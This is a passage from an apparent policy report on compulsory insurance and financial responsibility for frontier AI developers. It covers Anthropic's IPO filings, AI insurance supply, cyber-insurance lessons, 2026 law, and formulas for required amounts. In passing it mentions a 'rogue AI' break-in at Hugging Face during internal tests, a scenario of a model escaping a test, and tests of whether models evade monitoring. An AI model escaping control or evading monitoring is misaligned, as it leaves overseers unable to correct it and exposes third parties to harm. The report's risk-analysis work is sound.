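The evidence on what developers could pay is much better. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published the accounts that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the loss came mostly from an accounting rule that made the company revalue its notes as its shares became more valuable. Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in those six months and had $131 billion on hand.

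Anthropic's share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Existing shareholders had also planned to sell, so the money may not all have gone to the company.

Anthropic could now pay a $20 billion liability with 15% of the money it had before the share sale. Trout took $20 billion to be about the most that any company can insure commercially. In late 2025 he had thought that a liability of that size would probably bankrupt the start-ups, although Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise more money. He also concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

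A developer with that much money is judgment-proof only for much larger losses. The $131 billion would cover about two-thirds of the $200 billion cyberattack and less than 1% of a loss on the scale of COVID-19. Anthropic also needs most of the money for computing power, because it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion worth.

OpenAI's position is less clear. It filed for its share sale confidentially in June 2026, when investors valued it at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so the available figures come from the press. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, relays a Financial Times report that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, noted that it had no debt and that its capital spending was only $46 million a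 quarter. Accident victims would therefore not have to compete with lenders, but such low spending on buildings and machines leaves few things that a court could sell to compensate them.

### Why a valuation may not survive an accident

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Even a company valued this highly may be unable to pay for an accident by selling more shares. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, and an accident large enough to require the money would lower those expectations. The developer might have to withdraw the model, customers might leave, and regulators might stop it from releasing the next one.

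Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion causes $500 billion of damage. New investors would supply the money to pay for it only if they thought the business, not counting that debt, was still worth more than $500 billion. The company could therefore pay if the accident cut the value of its business by half, to $750 billion, but not if the value fell by three-quarters, to $375 billion. No one can say in advance which is more likely.

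Share prices can move a long way without any accident. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that they closed at just over $97. The company lost about $260 billion in market value within hours, more than the $200 billion cost of the cyberattack.

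BP survived the Deepwater Horizon spill partly because it still owned oil fields that it could sell or pump. Trout writes that an AI start-up's assets are mostly algorithms, brand and staff knowledge. These are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and California does not enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor. He also warns that investors might respond to a sudden liability by withdrawing instead of investing more money.

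The commitments to buy computing power would reduce what victims recover, because in an American bankruptcy victims normally rank equally with other unsecured creditors. If a failed developer had $100 billion left, owed victims $100 billion and faced claims of $300 billion from suppliers for cancelled contracts, the victims would get a quarter of what they were owed. A developer that uses its own balance sheet to prove it can pay may therefore be offering the same kind of security as the coal companies' self-bonds, which looked sound until the price of coal fell.

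Alphabet and Microsoft are in a stronger position, because most of their income comes from other businesses that an AI accident might not touch.

### Cover for the developers

Frontier developers can buy little insurance compared with any of these sums. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks through the broker Aon. That is a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement and less than the $500 million that every American nuclear site must carry. Kevin Kalinich, an Aon executive, said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for the companies that provide the models.

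No comparable total for Anthropic appears to be public. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the settlement, that insuring its directors and officers is becoming more expensive, and that it has given some uncapped indemnities. Anthropic also told investors that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident.

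Companies list even unlikely dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about the availability of insurance, because Anthropic has tried to buy it.

Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive insurer, an insurance company that the insured firm owns. A captive can set money aside for claims, but it adds to the money the developer already had only if it buys reinsurance from outside.

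### Cover for everyone else

A small insurance market serves businesses that use AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold policies that pay if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla offers up to $25 million in coverage for errors such as invented answers, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs Trout, offers up to $50 million. Even if a frontier developer could buy both policies, it would have at most $75 million in coverage.

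General insurers are moving to exclude AI from their policies. Standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026, and more than 60 insurers have applied to use some form of AI exclusion. State regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests by April. One insurer's wording excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover for a claim merely because someone alleges that AI was used. Insurers don't always add the exclusions they apply for, however. AIG obtained permission but said that it had no plans to use it.

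CSIS reproduces a chart that compares 14 AI risks with eight types of business insurance, and treats it as showing what businesses can't insure. The chart marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count overstates the gap, because a business needs only one policy to cover a given risk. If each of the 14 risks were fully covered by exactly one type of policy, 98 of the 112 combinations would still be exclusions.

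Trout found in 2025 that insurance brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, and that courts tend to favour the customer when the wording is ambiguous. But he considers it nearly certain that these policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, all of which could cause large losses. A cyberattack that shut down a power grid could be excluded both as a warlike act and as a failure of critical infrastructure.

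Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who study insurance law, expect the worry about insurability to pass. They argued in May 2026 that a dedicated AI insurance market would develop as the cyber market did. CSIS is less optimistic about how quickly this will happen, and recommends licensing independent bodies to verify AI systems. Fathom, which developed the licensing idea, funded CSIS's research. Even if Abraham and Sharkey are right about businesses that use AI, insurers that cover a chatbot's mistakes may not cover a developer against a catastrophe.

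### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance took about 20 years to become a normal product, and insurers still struggled to measure what they were insuring. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) attributes this difficulty first to missing data. American companies had to report thefts of personal data but not most other attacks, and they kept quiet about those to protect their reputations. Most early policies therefore covered little except data breaches, the one kind of incident insurers could count.

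The claims data that cyber insurers did collect went out of date because attackers changed their methods. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which missed important details such as how a company had set up its encryption, and they hesitated to inspect more closely because a customer could go to a less demanding competitor. Most based premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing.

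They also had trouble learning which precautions worked. After an attack, the lawyers overseeing the investigation sometimes preferred not to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the information helped someone sue.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be at least as bad for AI. If a criminal uses an AI model to write malicious software, the victim and its insurer may never find out that a model was used. They make an exception for frequent, visible harms, such as self-driving car crashes, for which insurers could build reliable risk models.

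Weil replies that insurers have never waited for complete records. They covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses, and they need only a price at which they are willing to sell coverage. This is a fair answer for a policy with a fixed limit, because its price depends much less on the worst case. It does not help a regulator decide how large the limit should be, and Weil accepts that premiums would not reflect the most extreme risks.

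Data on losses from frontier AI may improve faster than data for cyber insurance did. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 gives frontier developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, and California and New York have also passed laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If the reports include costs, they would begin to supply the missing data on moderate losses, but the frequency and size of rare, extreme losses would take far longer to estimate.

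### The law in late 2026

No law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to set a required amount of financial responsibility for frontier AI developers, and none of the main pending American proposals is known to do so.

California's 2025 law comes closest to putting a dollar figure on a catastrophe. It caps penalties at $1 million for major incidents, including those that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. These penalties do not compensate victims, and developers do not have to prove in advance that they can pay them. Schwarcz and Wolff note that the governor had vetoed an earlier bill that relied more on liability.

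The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. Weil wants to add compulsory insurance and says this would take an amendment, so the bill as introduced evidently lacks it. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a proposed Senate framework on catastrophic risks and a draft proposal that would make it easier to sue developers.

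The Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, but Eastland expects conflict over who will pay (*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026).

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, would go further. According to the summary in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the bill would make developers pay for catastrophic harm even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. Such harm includes 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. The summary lists no duty to carry insurance. Without such a duty, the bill would increase developers' liability without increasing their ability to pay, so Shavell's problem would remain for any loss larger than a developer's assets.

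The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but fines do not compensate victims. The European Commission withdrew a proposal on AI liability in 2025. A revised directive on defective products now covers software, which may make it easier to sue, but it does not require developers to show that they could pay damages.

China is encouraging the supply of AI insurance. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines that name AI as a priority for specialised insurance and call for a national system of risk reserves. CSIS describes these measures as ways to help companies adopt AI, and mentions no amount that developers must hold.

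## Frontier AI: amounts from size, cost or modelled loss

Regulators in older industries have used four methods to set required amounts without relying on what insurers will sell: a fixed sum, a proxy based on size, an estimate of known costs and a model of possible losses. Applying each method to a hypothetical frontier AI developer shows which facts the method requires and what amount it produces.

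| Fact | Value | Method that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation behind its largest model | 8 × 10^25 operations | Size proxy |
| Revenue last year | $10 billion | Size proxy |
| Users | 200 million people and 50,000 businesses | Size proxy, estimated cost |
| Results on capability tests | 140 on a general index | Size proxy |
| Price of responding to an incident | Quotes from contractors | Estimated cost |
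| Chance and size of accidents | Experts' estimates | Modelled loss |

A fixed sum needs none of these facts once the law has settled which companies it covers.

### A sum per accident

Under California's vehicle code, a manufacturer must show that it can pay $5 million before it tests autonomous vehicles on public roads. In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. An operator would have owed at most €2 million for deaths and injuries, and €1 million for property damage and some economic losses. Each cap applied to all the victims of one operation of a system, so 200 injured people sharing the €2 million would have received €10,000 each. The European Commission left compulsory insurance out of its later liability proposal, which it then withdrew.

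A sum per accident suits cars fairly well, because a crash usually harms only the few people near it, crashes are easy to count, and millions of past ones show what injuries cost. Self-driving cars share software, so one bad update could cause many crashes, but each would still be a separate event with its own victims.

A single accident is much harder to define for a general-purpose model. Suppose the hypothetical developer must hold $5 million per accident, and a faulty update corrupts the records of 10,000 businesses. The developer must hold $5 million, or $500 per business, if this counts as one accident, and $50 billion if it counts as 10,000.

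A regulator could avoid this problem by fixing a yearly total for each developer. Weil proposes that insurance policies should cover all of a developer's operations for one year at a time. The insurer would reassess the risk after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Legislators could write a yearly total in one sentence, no developer could dispute the calculation, and an insurer would know the most it could lose. But $5 million would be too small. The hypothetical developer earns that much in less than five hours, and an insurer with so little at stake would not spend much on inspections. Trout argues for a narrow, deep requirement that covers a few major developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, rather than a broad, shallow one. The $500 million required for a nuclear site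 would be closer to that, though there is no AI-specific reason to choose that sum. A fixed sum can also be hard to raise later, as the trucking minimum shows.

### Computation as a kind of tonnage

Training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to create a model, is the obvious counterpart to a ship's tonnage. California's 2025 AI safety law already uses it to define the "frontier developers" it covers. According to the National Law Review, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The strictest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

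Legislators could go further and make the required amount rise with computation, as the oil amount rises with gross tons. Developers plan training runs in advance, so they could calculate the amount before starting. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* calls for any future definition of a frontier developer to be simple, verifiable by outsiders, and clear enough that developers can tell in advance whether they meet it.

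The main weakness of measuring a model by its computation is that outsiders can't easily verify the figure. A ship's tonnage appears on an official certificate, but outsiders have had to guess how much computation goes into a model, and their guesses have often been too high. One commenter in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started by backslashN (2026), had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Anthropic disclosed more, he concluded that some of them probably used less than a third of that. California's law also counts all operations alike, even though they differ in precision.

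A more basic difference is that a ship's tonnage limits how much oil it can spill, whereas computation does not limit the harm a model can do.

### How a computation formula would drift

A gross ton holds as much oil today as it did in 1990, but a computing operation now yields far more capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of capability growth in recent years. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, counting the later stages of training.

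A rule that began at 10^26 operations would therefore not cover most of that year's Claude models and would require nothing from the hypothetical developer. It might still cover Anthropic, because Anthropic's largest models may exceed the threshold.

Even without a minimum, the formula would go out of date. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025 and compared how much computation each combination needed to reach the same test results. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of about 44, which means the computation needed fell by almost half each year on average.

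Suppose the law demands $6.25 for every 10^18 operations in a developer's largest model. The hypothetical developer would need $500 million. If efficiency kept improving at that rate, the amount for an equally capable model t years later would be

$500 million × 44^(−t/6).

That gives about $266 million after one year, $75 million after three and $11 million after six. The formula would lose four-fifths of its value in about two and a half years, compared with forty years for the trucking minimum.

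The amount for the largest developers might still rise, because they also use more computation each year. The gap would appear first among the developers behind them, who could match today's best models with much less computation and hold very little security.

A regulator could adjust the rate for efficiency, as the Coast Guard adjusts the oil limits for inflation, but there is no official index of algorithmic progress. Patel and Han's figure would be a poor substitute because it comes from fairly easy tests of models far smaller than commercial ones. The formula would also miss gains from computation used after training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, describes models whose results keep improving as users use more computation on a task, well beyond the most used on any task in training.

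Computation is a reasonable way to decide which companies to examine more closely. Frontier training is expensive, and Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But a computation-based measure of how much security a company should hold would need recalibrating almost every year.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, to help companies decide when to slow down. Pretraining loss is a model's error in predicting text before the developer trains it further to solve problems and follow instructions. It reflects better algorithms and data as well as more computation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of METR, an AI evaluation organization, who thinks pretraining loss is a much better measure than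 computation alone.

It would still be a poor basis for a required amount. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison with Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

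A formula based on loss would set the same amount for the first three models and the highest amount for GPT-4.5, although o3 was more capable. The difference in capability comes largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Each company also measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so an official could not compare two companies' figures without a common test.

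The measure could also change how developers work. Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push them to use more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. A required amount that rose with pretraining progress would create a similar incentive. The oil formula likewise gives barge owners a reason to stay at or below 3,000 tons.

### Revenue and users

Revenue rises with a model's use, auditors check it, and it roughly tracks what a developer can afford. But legislators can bargain over it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised the 2025 law's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition. Michigan legislators considered a threshold based on spending instead. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, their bill would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past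 year and at least $5 million on a single model. Spending has the same weakness as computation, because better methods make a given capability cheaper.

Suppose three laws each require the hypothetical developer to show $500 million of financial responsibility today. One sets the amount by computation at the rate above, one at 5% of revenue, and one at $2.50 per individual user. The developer's next decisions would affect the three amounts very differently.

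| Change | Computation | Revenue | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| It replaces its largest model with an equally capable one that took half the computation | $250 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| It halves its prices and usage stays the same | $500 million | $250 million | $500 million |
| It gives another 200 million people free access | $500 million | $500 million | $1 billion |
| It trains a more dangerous model with the same computation and uses it only internally | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |

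The last row is the most worrying, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal tests.

User numbers are a sensible guide to the risk of everyday mistakes, such as bad financial advice, because more users mean more chances for error. They work poorly for misuse, since one criminal with a capable model can do more harm than a million harmless users. User counts can also be disputed. A story listed with Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) concerns doubts about OpenAI's count of 1.2 billion ChatGPT users.

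### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Tests of what a model can do come closer to measuring the hazard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a test in which novices attempt a simulated biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. Some developers already state in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous without stronger safeguards.

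A law could base the required amount on the results of capability tests. It might require $500 million in financial responsibility from every frontier developer, and $2 billion from one whose model lets novices carry out a serious cyberattack. Unlike the other proxies, this one would cover a dangerous model that took little compute to train or that the developer uses only internally. Weil expects insurers to base premiums partly on capability tests, so insurers and regulators could use the same evidence.

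Turning a test score into dollars is much harder. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, so a ten-point gain need not mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Suppose a regulator requires $500 million for a model that scores 130. If the amount rises in proportion to the score, a model that scores 149 needs $573 million. If the amount doubles every ten points, the same model needs about $1.9 billion. The regulator cannot tell from the scores alone which rule better matches the harm a model could cause.

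Broad tiers avoid that conversion, but a single test result could then be worth $1.5 billion to a developer. A developer that runs its own tests could stop looking for better ways to bring out a model's abilities. Test results also depend on how much computation testers use. If a model keeps improving with more, a test that stops at $1,000 of computation may miss what an attacker could do with $100,000.

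To inform decisions about pacing AI development, Kaplan proposes independent auditors with access to AI companies, along with a capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. A regulator could use the same auditors to assign tiers, although more than one team should check any result near a tier boundary.

Any tiers would also need frequent revision. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

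The definition of a frontier developer has the same problem. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models and a narrow one misses dangerous ones. California dropped a proposal to let its attorney general adjust the definitions and instead told the Department of Technology to recommend changes. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, according to California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and the legislature must still act on them. For required amounts, it would be better to let a regulator move the tiers, because several new models could be released during a year's delay.

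### What a response would cost

Mining regulators estimate the cost of restoring land. An AI regulator could likewise estimate the cost of the work needed after an incident or after a developer fails.

Guarding a developer's models is the closest match to restoration. Every developer will eventually retire its models, and a bankrupt developer will leave weights that thieves or hostile governments may want. A court-appointed trustee would have little money to protect the weights and a duty to raise cash for creditors. Other work with a market price includes notifying customers, moving essential users to another system and investigating what went wrong.

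The figures below are invented, but a regulator could get real ones from security firms, data centres and companies that handle data breaches.

| Work for the hypothetical developer | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notify users and businesses | 5 cents per user and $400 per business | $30 million |
| Guard the weights | Two years at $40 million a year | $80 million |
| Respond to an incident | 200 specialists for 130 days at $2,000 a day | $52 million |
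| Investigate independently | One contract | $20 million |
| **Direct cost** | | **$182 million** |
| Supervision, overhead and unforeseen work | 30% | $54.6 million |
| **Required amount** | | **$236.6 million** |

An error in one line would usually have a limited effect on the total. If guarding the weights cost twice as much, the total would rise by $104 million, or 44%. An estimate of losses from a modelled catastrophe can change by far more when one assumption changes. The developer could also reduce the amount by preparing, for example by arranging for another company to guard the weights if the developer failed. This would directly reward good planning, much as a mine that keeps less land open has a lower bond.

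But the estimate leaves out harm to other people, which is the main reason for requiring financial security. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the money could pay to investigate and to secure the systems, but it would not compensate a hospital that lost patient records or a company that had to close for a week.

The method also depends on a developer's ability to withdraw its model. Once a developer releases the weights, anyone can copy them, and no contractor can retrieve every copy. A regulator could estimate the cost of warning people or repairing vulnerable software, but the work would have no clear end, as with a mine that pollutes water indefinitely.

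The law would also have to define which incidents release the money. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's view that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the California law's threshold for reporting an incident. Security that paid out only for reportable incidents would therefore have paid nothing. A response fund should use a lower threshold, especially since a quick response may prevent a small incident from becoming a large one.

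### A modelled loss for AI

The FAA's method for rocket launches estimates harm to third parties, which a response budget does not. A regulator could adapt it in six steps:

1. choose scenarios, such as a criminal using the model for a cyberattack or the model escaping from a test;
2. estimate how often each would occur without the developer's model, and how often with it;
3. estimate a range of losses for each, including a small chance of very large ones;
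4. decide how much of each loss the developer would owe in law;
5. simulate many years and record the total owed in each;
6. set the required amount at the loss that has an accepted chance of being exceeded.

Researchers have begun to supply the second and third steps. In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which contains nine models of AI-assisted attacks. Each divides an attack into stages and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. Human experts and language models imitating experts estimated these factors from scores on two hacking tests, and a simulation combined their estimates.

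A simplified version for the hypothetical developer uses one scenario. Suppose criminals make 20 serious attempts a year with the help of its model. Each attempt would succeed 1% of the time without the model and 1.5% of the time with it. The model therefore adds 20 × 0.005, or 0.1, successful attacks a year. Suppose also that a successful attack costs at least $100 million, that losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.2, and that the regulator accepts a one in 200 chance each year that losses will exceed the required amount. If λ is the yearly number of added attacks, m the minimum loss, q the accepted chance and a the tail index, the required amount is approximately

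A = m × (λ/q)^(1/a) = $100 million × 20^(1/1.2) ≈ $1.2 billion.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Required amount |
|---|---|
| None | $1.2 billion |
| The model raises the success rate to 1.1%, not 1.5% | $0.3 billion |
| The model raises the success rate to 2% | $2.2 billion |
| The developer owes for every successful attack that used its model | $3.0 billion |
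| The tail index is 0.74, as Henderson and colleagues found for cyber events | $5.7 billion |
| The accepted chance is one in 10,000 | $32 billion |

The highest result is about 100 times the lowest, though none of the rows uses an outlandish assumption. If the tail index and the accepted chance both change, the amount is $1.1 trillion. If the model raised the success rate only to 1.02%, the chance of a successful attack would be below the threshold and the amount would be zero. The US government chose such a strict threshold for rockets because of the same problem.

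More testing would slowly narrow some of these gaps. A trial would need about 7,700 attempts with the model and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 1.5%. Automated agents could make that many attempts in a simulated network, but a trial that large with human novices would be impractical. No test of a model can determine the tail index, because that depends on how damage spreads between companies.

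The third change depends on how courts would assign liability. A developer might owe nothing for an attack that would have succeeded without its model, or a court might hold it partly responsible for every attack that used the model. A regulator would have to choose between these assumptions before the courts had decided many cases.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, objects more fundamentally that nobody can determine the probability or severity of AI risks. She argues that more effort should therefore go into compensation and response after harm occurs. Her objection is a good reason to distrust a precise figure for a catastrophe, but a regulator must still choose an amount, and with a model people can at least see which assumption they disagree about.

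Her classification of risks also suggests where modelling could work. She separates harms with identifiable victims and measurable losses from those that spread through whole societies. A faulty AI model that deletes customers' data belongs in the first group, and a regulator could estimate the loss from the number of customers and the cost of recovery. For a pandemic or an attack on several power grids, almost every number would be an expert's estimate.

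A regulator could therefore limit the model to scenarios in which at least some inputs come from tests or past claims, and accept a fairly high chance of a shortfall, such as one in 200. It could ask several groups of experts separately for ranges, publish all their answers, and show how the amount would change under each group's view. Disagreement about the most extreme scenarios would then not determine the amount. However, the amount would reflect only the losses in the model, so the law would need another way to deal with the rest.

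Publication matters because developers would have the best information and the most to gain from a low estimate. Launch companies, for example, cannot easily check the amounts the FAA sets. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. A regulator could apply the same rule to developers who supply data for its model. Some details of an attack scenario would have to stay secret, but the frequencies, losses and legal assumptions would not.

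An open loss model would also give developers a clear reason to make their systems safer. If better monitoring blocked half of the 20 yearly attempts in the example, the required amount would fall from $1.2 billion to about $680 million. The developer would have to prove that the monitoring worked, and the regulator would have to check again after each major release.

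## Frontier AI: amounts from insurance supply and shared payments

A regulator who distrusts every loss model could base the required amount on the insurance that developers can buy, as Congress did for reactors in 1957. Frontier AI developers can still buy very little. OpenAI's cover for new AI risks is at most $300 million, and Semafor noted that accounts of the sum conflict. Most proposals of this kind therefore try to increase the supply of insurance while requiring it, or make developers pay towards one another's accidents.

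### A shallow requirement and a deep one

In his December 2025 article, Trout compares two ways of writing an insurance requirement for AI.

| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Required amount | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide range, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
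| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers may not exclude infrastructure failures or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
| Acceptable insurers | Any, including captives | Outside insurers with a high credit rating |

Trout expects insurers to compete to sell small policies, making a modest effort to model the risk and learning the rest from claims. An insurer with $2 billion at stake on one developer could not safely wait for claims, so it would have to study the risk first.

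The $2 billion is meant to give an insurer enough to lose that it will inspect, much like the test that the 1979 trucking commission proposed. The amount is close to the largest single policies Trout found (in the low billions, for airlines and nuclear operators) and does not come from an estimate of harm.

Trout concludes that being judgment-proof is not the industry's main problem. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He is more worried about the race for customers and about safety research that rivals can copy for free. An insurer that covered the whole industry would gain from such research even when no single developer has a reason to pay for it.

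His price figures come from conversations with insurers, whom he does not name or count. They suggested that a few companies might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects that nobody would sell much more than $500 million. Other kinds of cover are far cheaper.

| Type of cover | Usual yearly price as a share of the limit |
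|---|---|
| One-reactor nuclear site | About 0.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 0.05% to 0.5% |
| Errors by technology companies | 0.3% to 3% |
| Catastrophes from frontier AI | 6% to 10% |

At these rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, and $2 billion would cost $120 million to $200 million if the same rates held. $200 million is about 0.6% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at the pace of early 2026, so supply is a bigger obstacle than price, at least for the largest developers.

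If insurers charged only for expected losses, a premium of 6% to 10% of the coverage would mean they expected to pay the full amount once every 10 to 17 years. They probably don't expect that, and much of the premium is instead a charge for uncertainty about the risk. Weil thinks this charge would be useful because a developer could reduce it by letting outsiders examine its models and safeguards.

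### A mutual or a compulsory pool

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) proposes two ways to fill the gap between $500 million and $2 billion. Developers could form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Or the government could set up a joint underwriting association, which makes insurers share a risk that none of them will take alone. Trout favors the mutual and would keep the association as a threat in case developers fail to cooperate. He expects the mutual to be cheaper, because it returns its surplus to its members, and to do more to prevent accidents, because developers could lend it their engineers.

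Nuclear power offers some evidence for this. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. After one utility ignored warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. Few outside inspectors of AI companies have similar power.

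*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026), is the newest version of the idea. It proposes a mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. Kvist and Dattani helped found the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs Trout and could gain from a law requiring developers to insure. Trout says he finished the research for his 2025 article before joining the company, and that it did not pay for the research.

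A mutual pools money that developers already have, so it needs time or upfront capital before it can pay a large claim. Suppose five developers each want $2 billion of cover and each pay $150 million a year. At $750 million a year, the mutual would need almost three years without a claim to save enough for one full payment. To have that amount from the start, it would need $400 million from each member. If one fault caused accidents at all five, the claims would come to $10 billion, and the members would in effect be paying for their own accidents.

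A compulsory pool would bring in outside money. American property and casualty insurers had a surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023. Policies of $2 billion for each of five developers would put $10 billion at risk, which is 0.9% of that surplus and less than a third of the $32.5 billion that insurers lost in the attacks of September 11, 2001. The insurers survived those losses, but many then stopped covering terrorism or limited how much coverage they sold. Insurers in a voluntary AI market might well do the same after the first large claim, which is an argument for making the pool compulsory.

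Antitrust law would restrict a mutual less than one might expect, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law. The Act does not protect boycotts, so the founding members could not arbitrarily keep a competitor out.

### Why Trout would ban captives

Alphabet and Microsoft already own captive insurers. If the law accepted them, Trout expects the largest companies to meet any requirement by insuring themselves, which would leave only smaller developers buying insurance in a thin and expensive market. He would therefore bar pure captives, which insure only their parent companies.

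The ban does little for victims of a company as rich as Alphabet, which could pay $2 billion with or without insurance. Its purpose is instead to involve an outside party that loses money if the developer is careless. It therefore works only if insurers can judge how careful a developer is, and Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer.

Trout replies that insurers can do more than set prices. Cyber insurers eventually refused to cover companies that lacked basic protections such as a second login step, and AI insurers could do the same with defences against known attacks on models. Even a premium based on crude measures, such as a company's size, would make it more expensive to release models widely and quickly. This answer is reasonable, but a crude premium doesn't reward a developer for precautions the insurer cannot see.

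A compromise would be to accept a captive that passes most of the risk to outside reinsurers. But those reinsurers would have to be willing to take on risk that ordinary insurers don't want.

### A liability limit of $200 billion

Before his work on the two mandates, Trout (2024) argued in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* for capping what a developer can owe for a catastrophe, on the model of the reactor law. He suggested that a limit much above $200 billion would probably make developers do less without making them more careful. He gives the figure as an example, with no calculation, and it is a hundred times the amount that his later article would require developers to insure.

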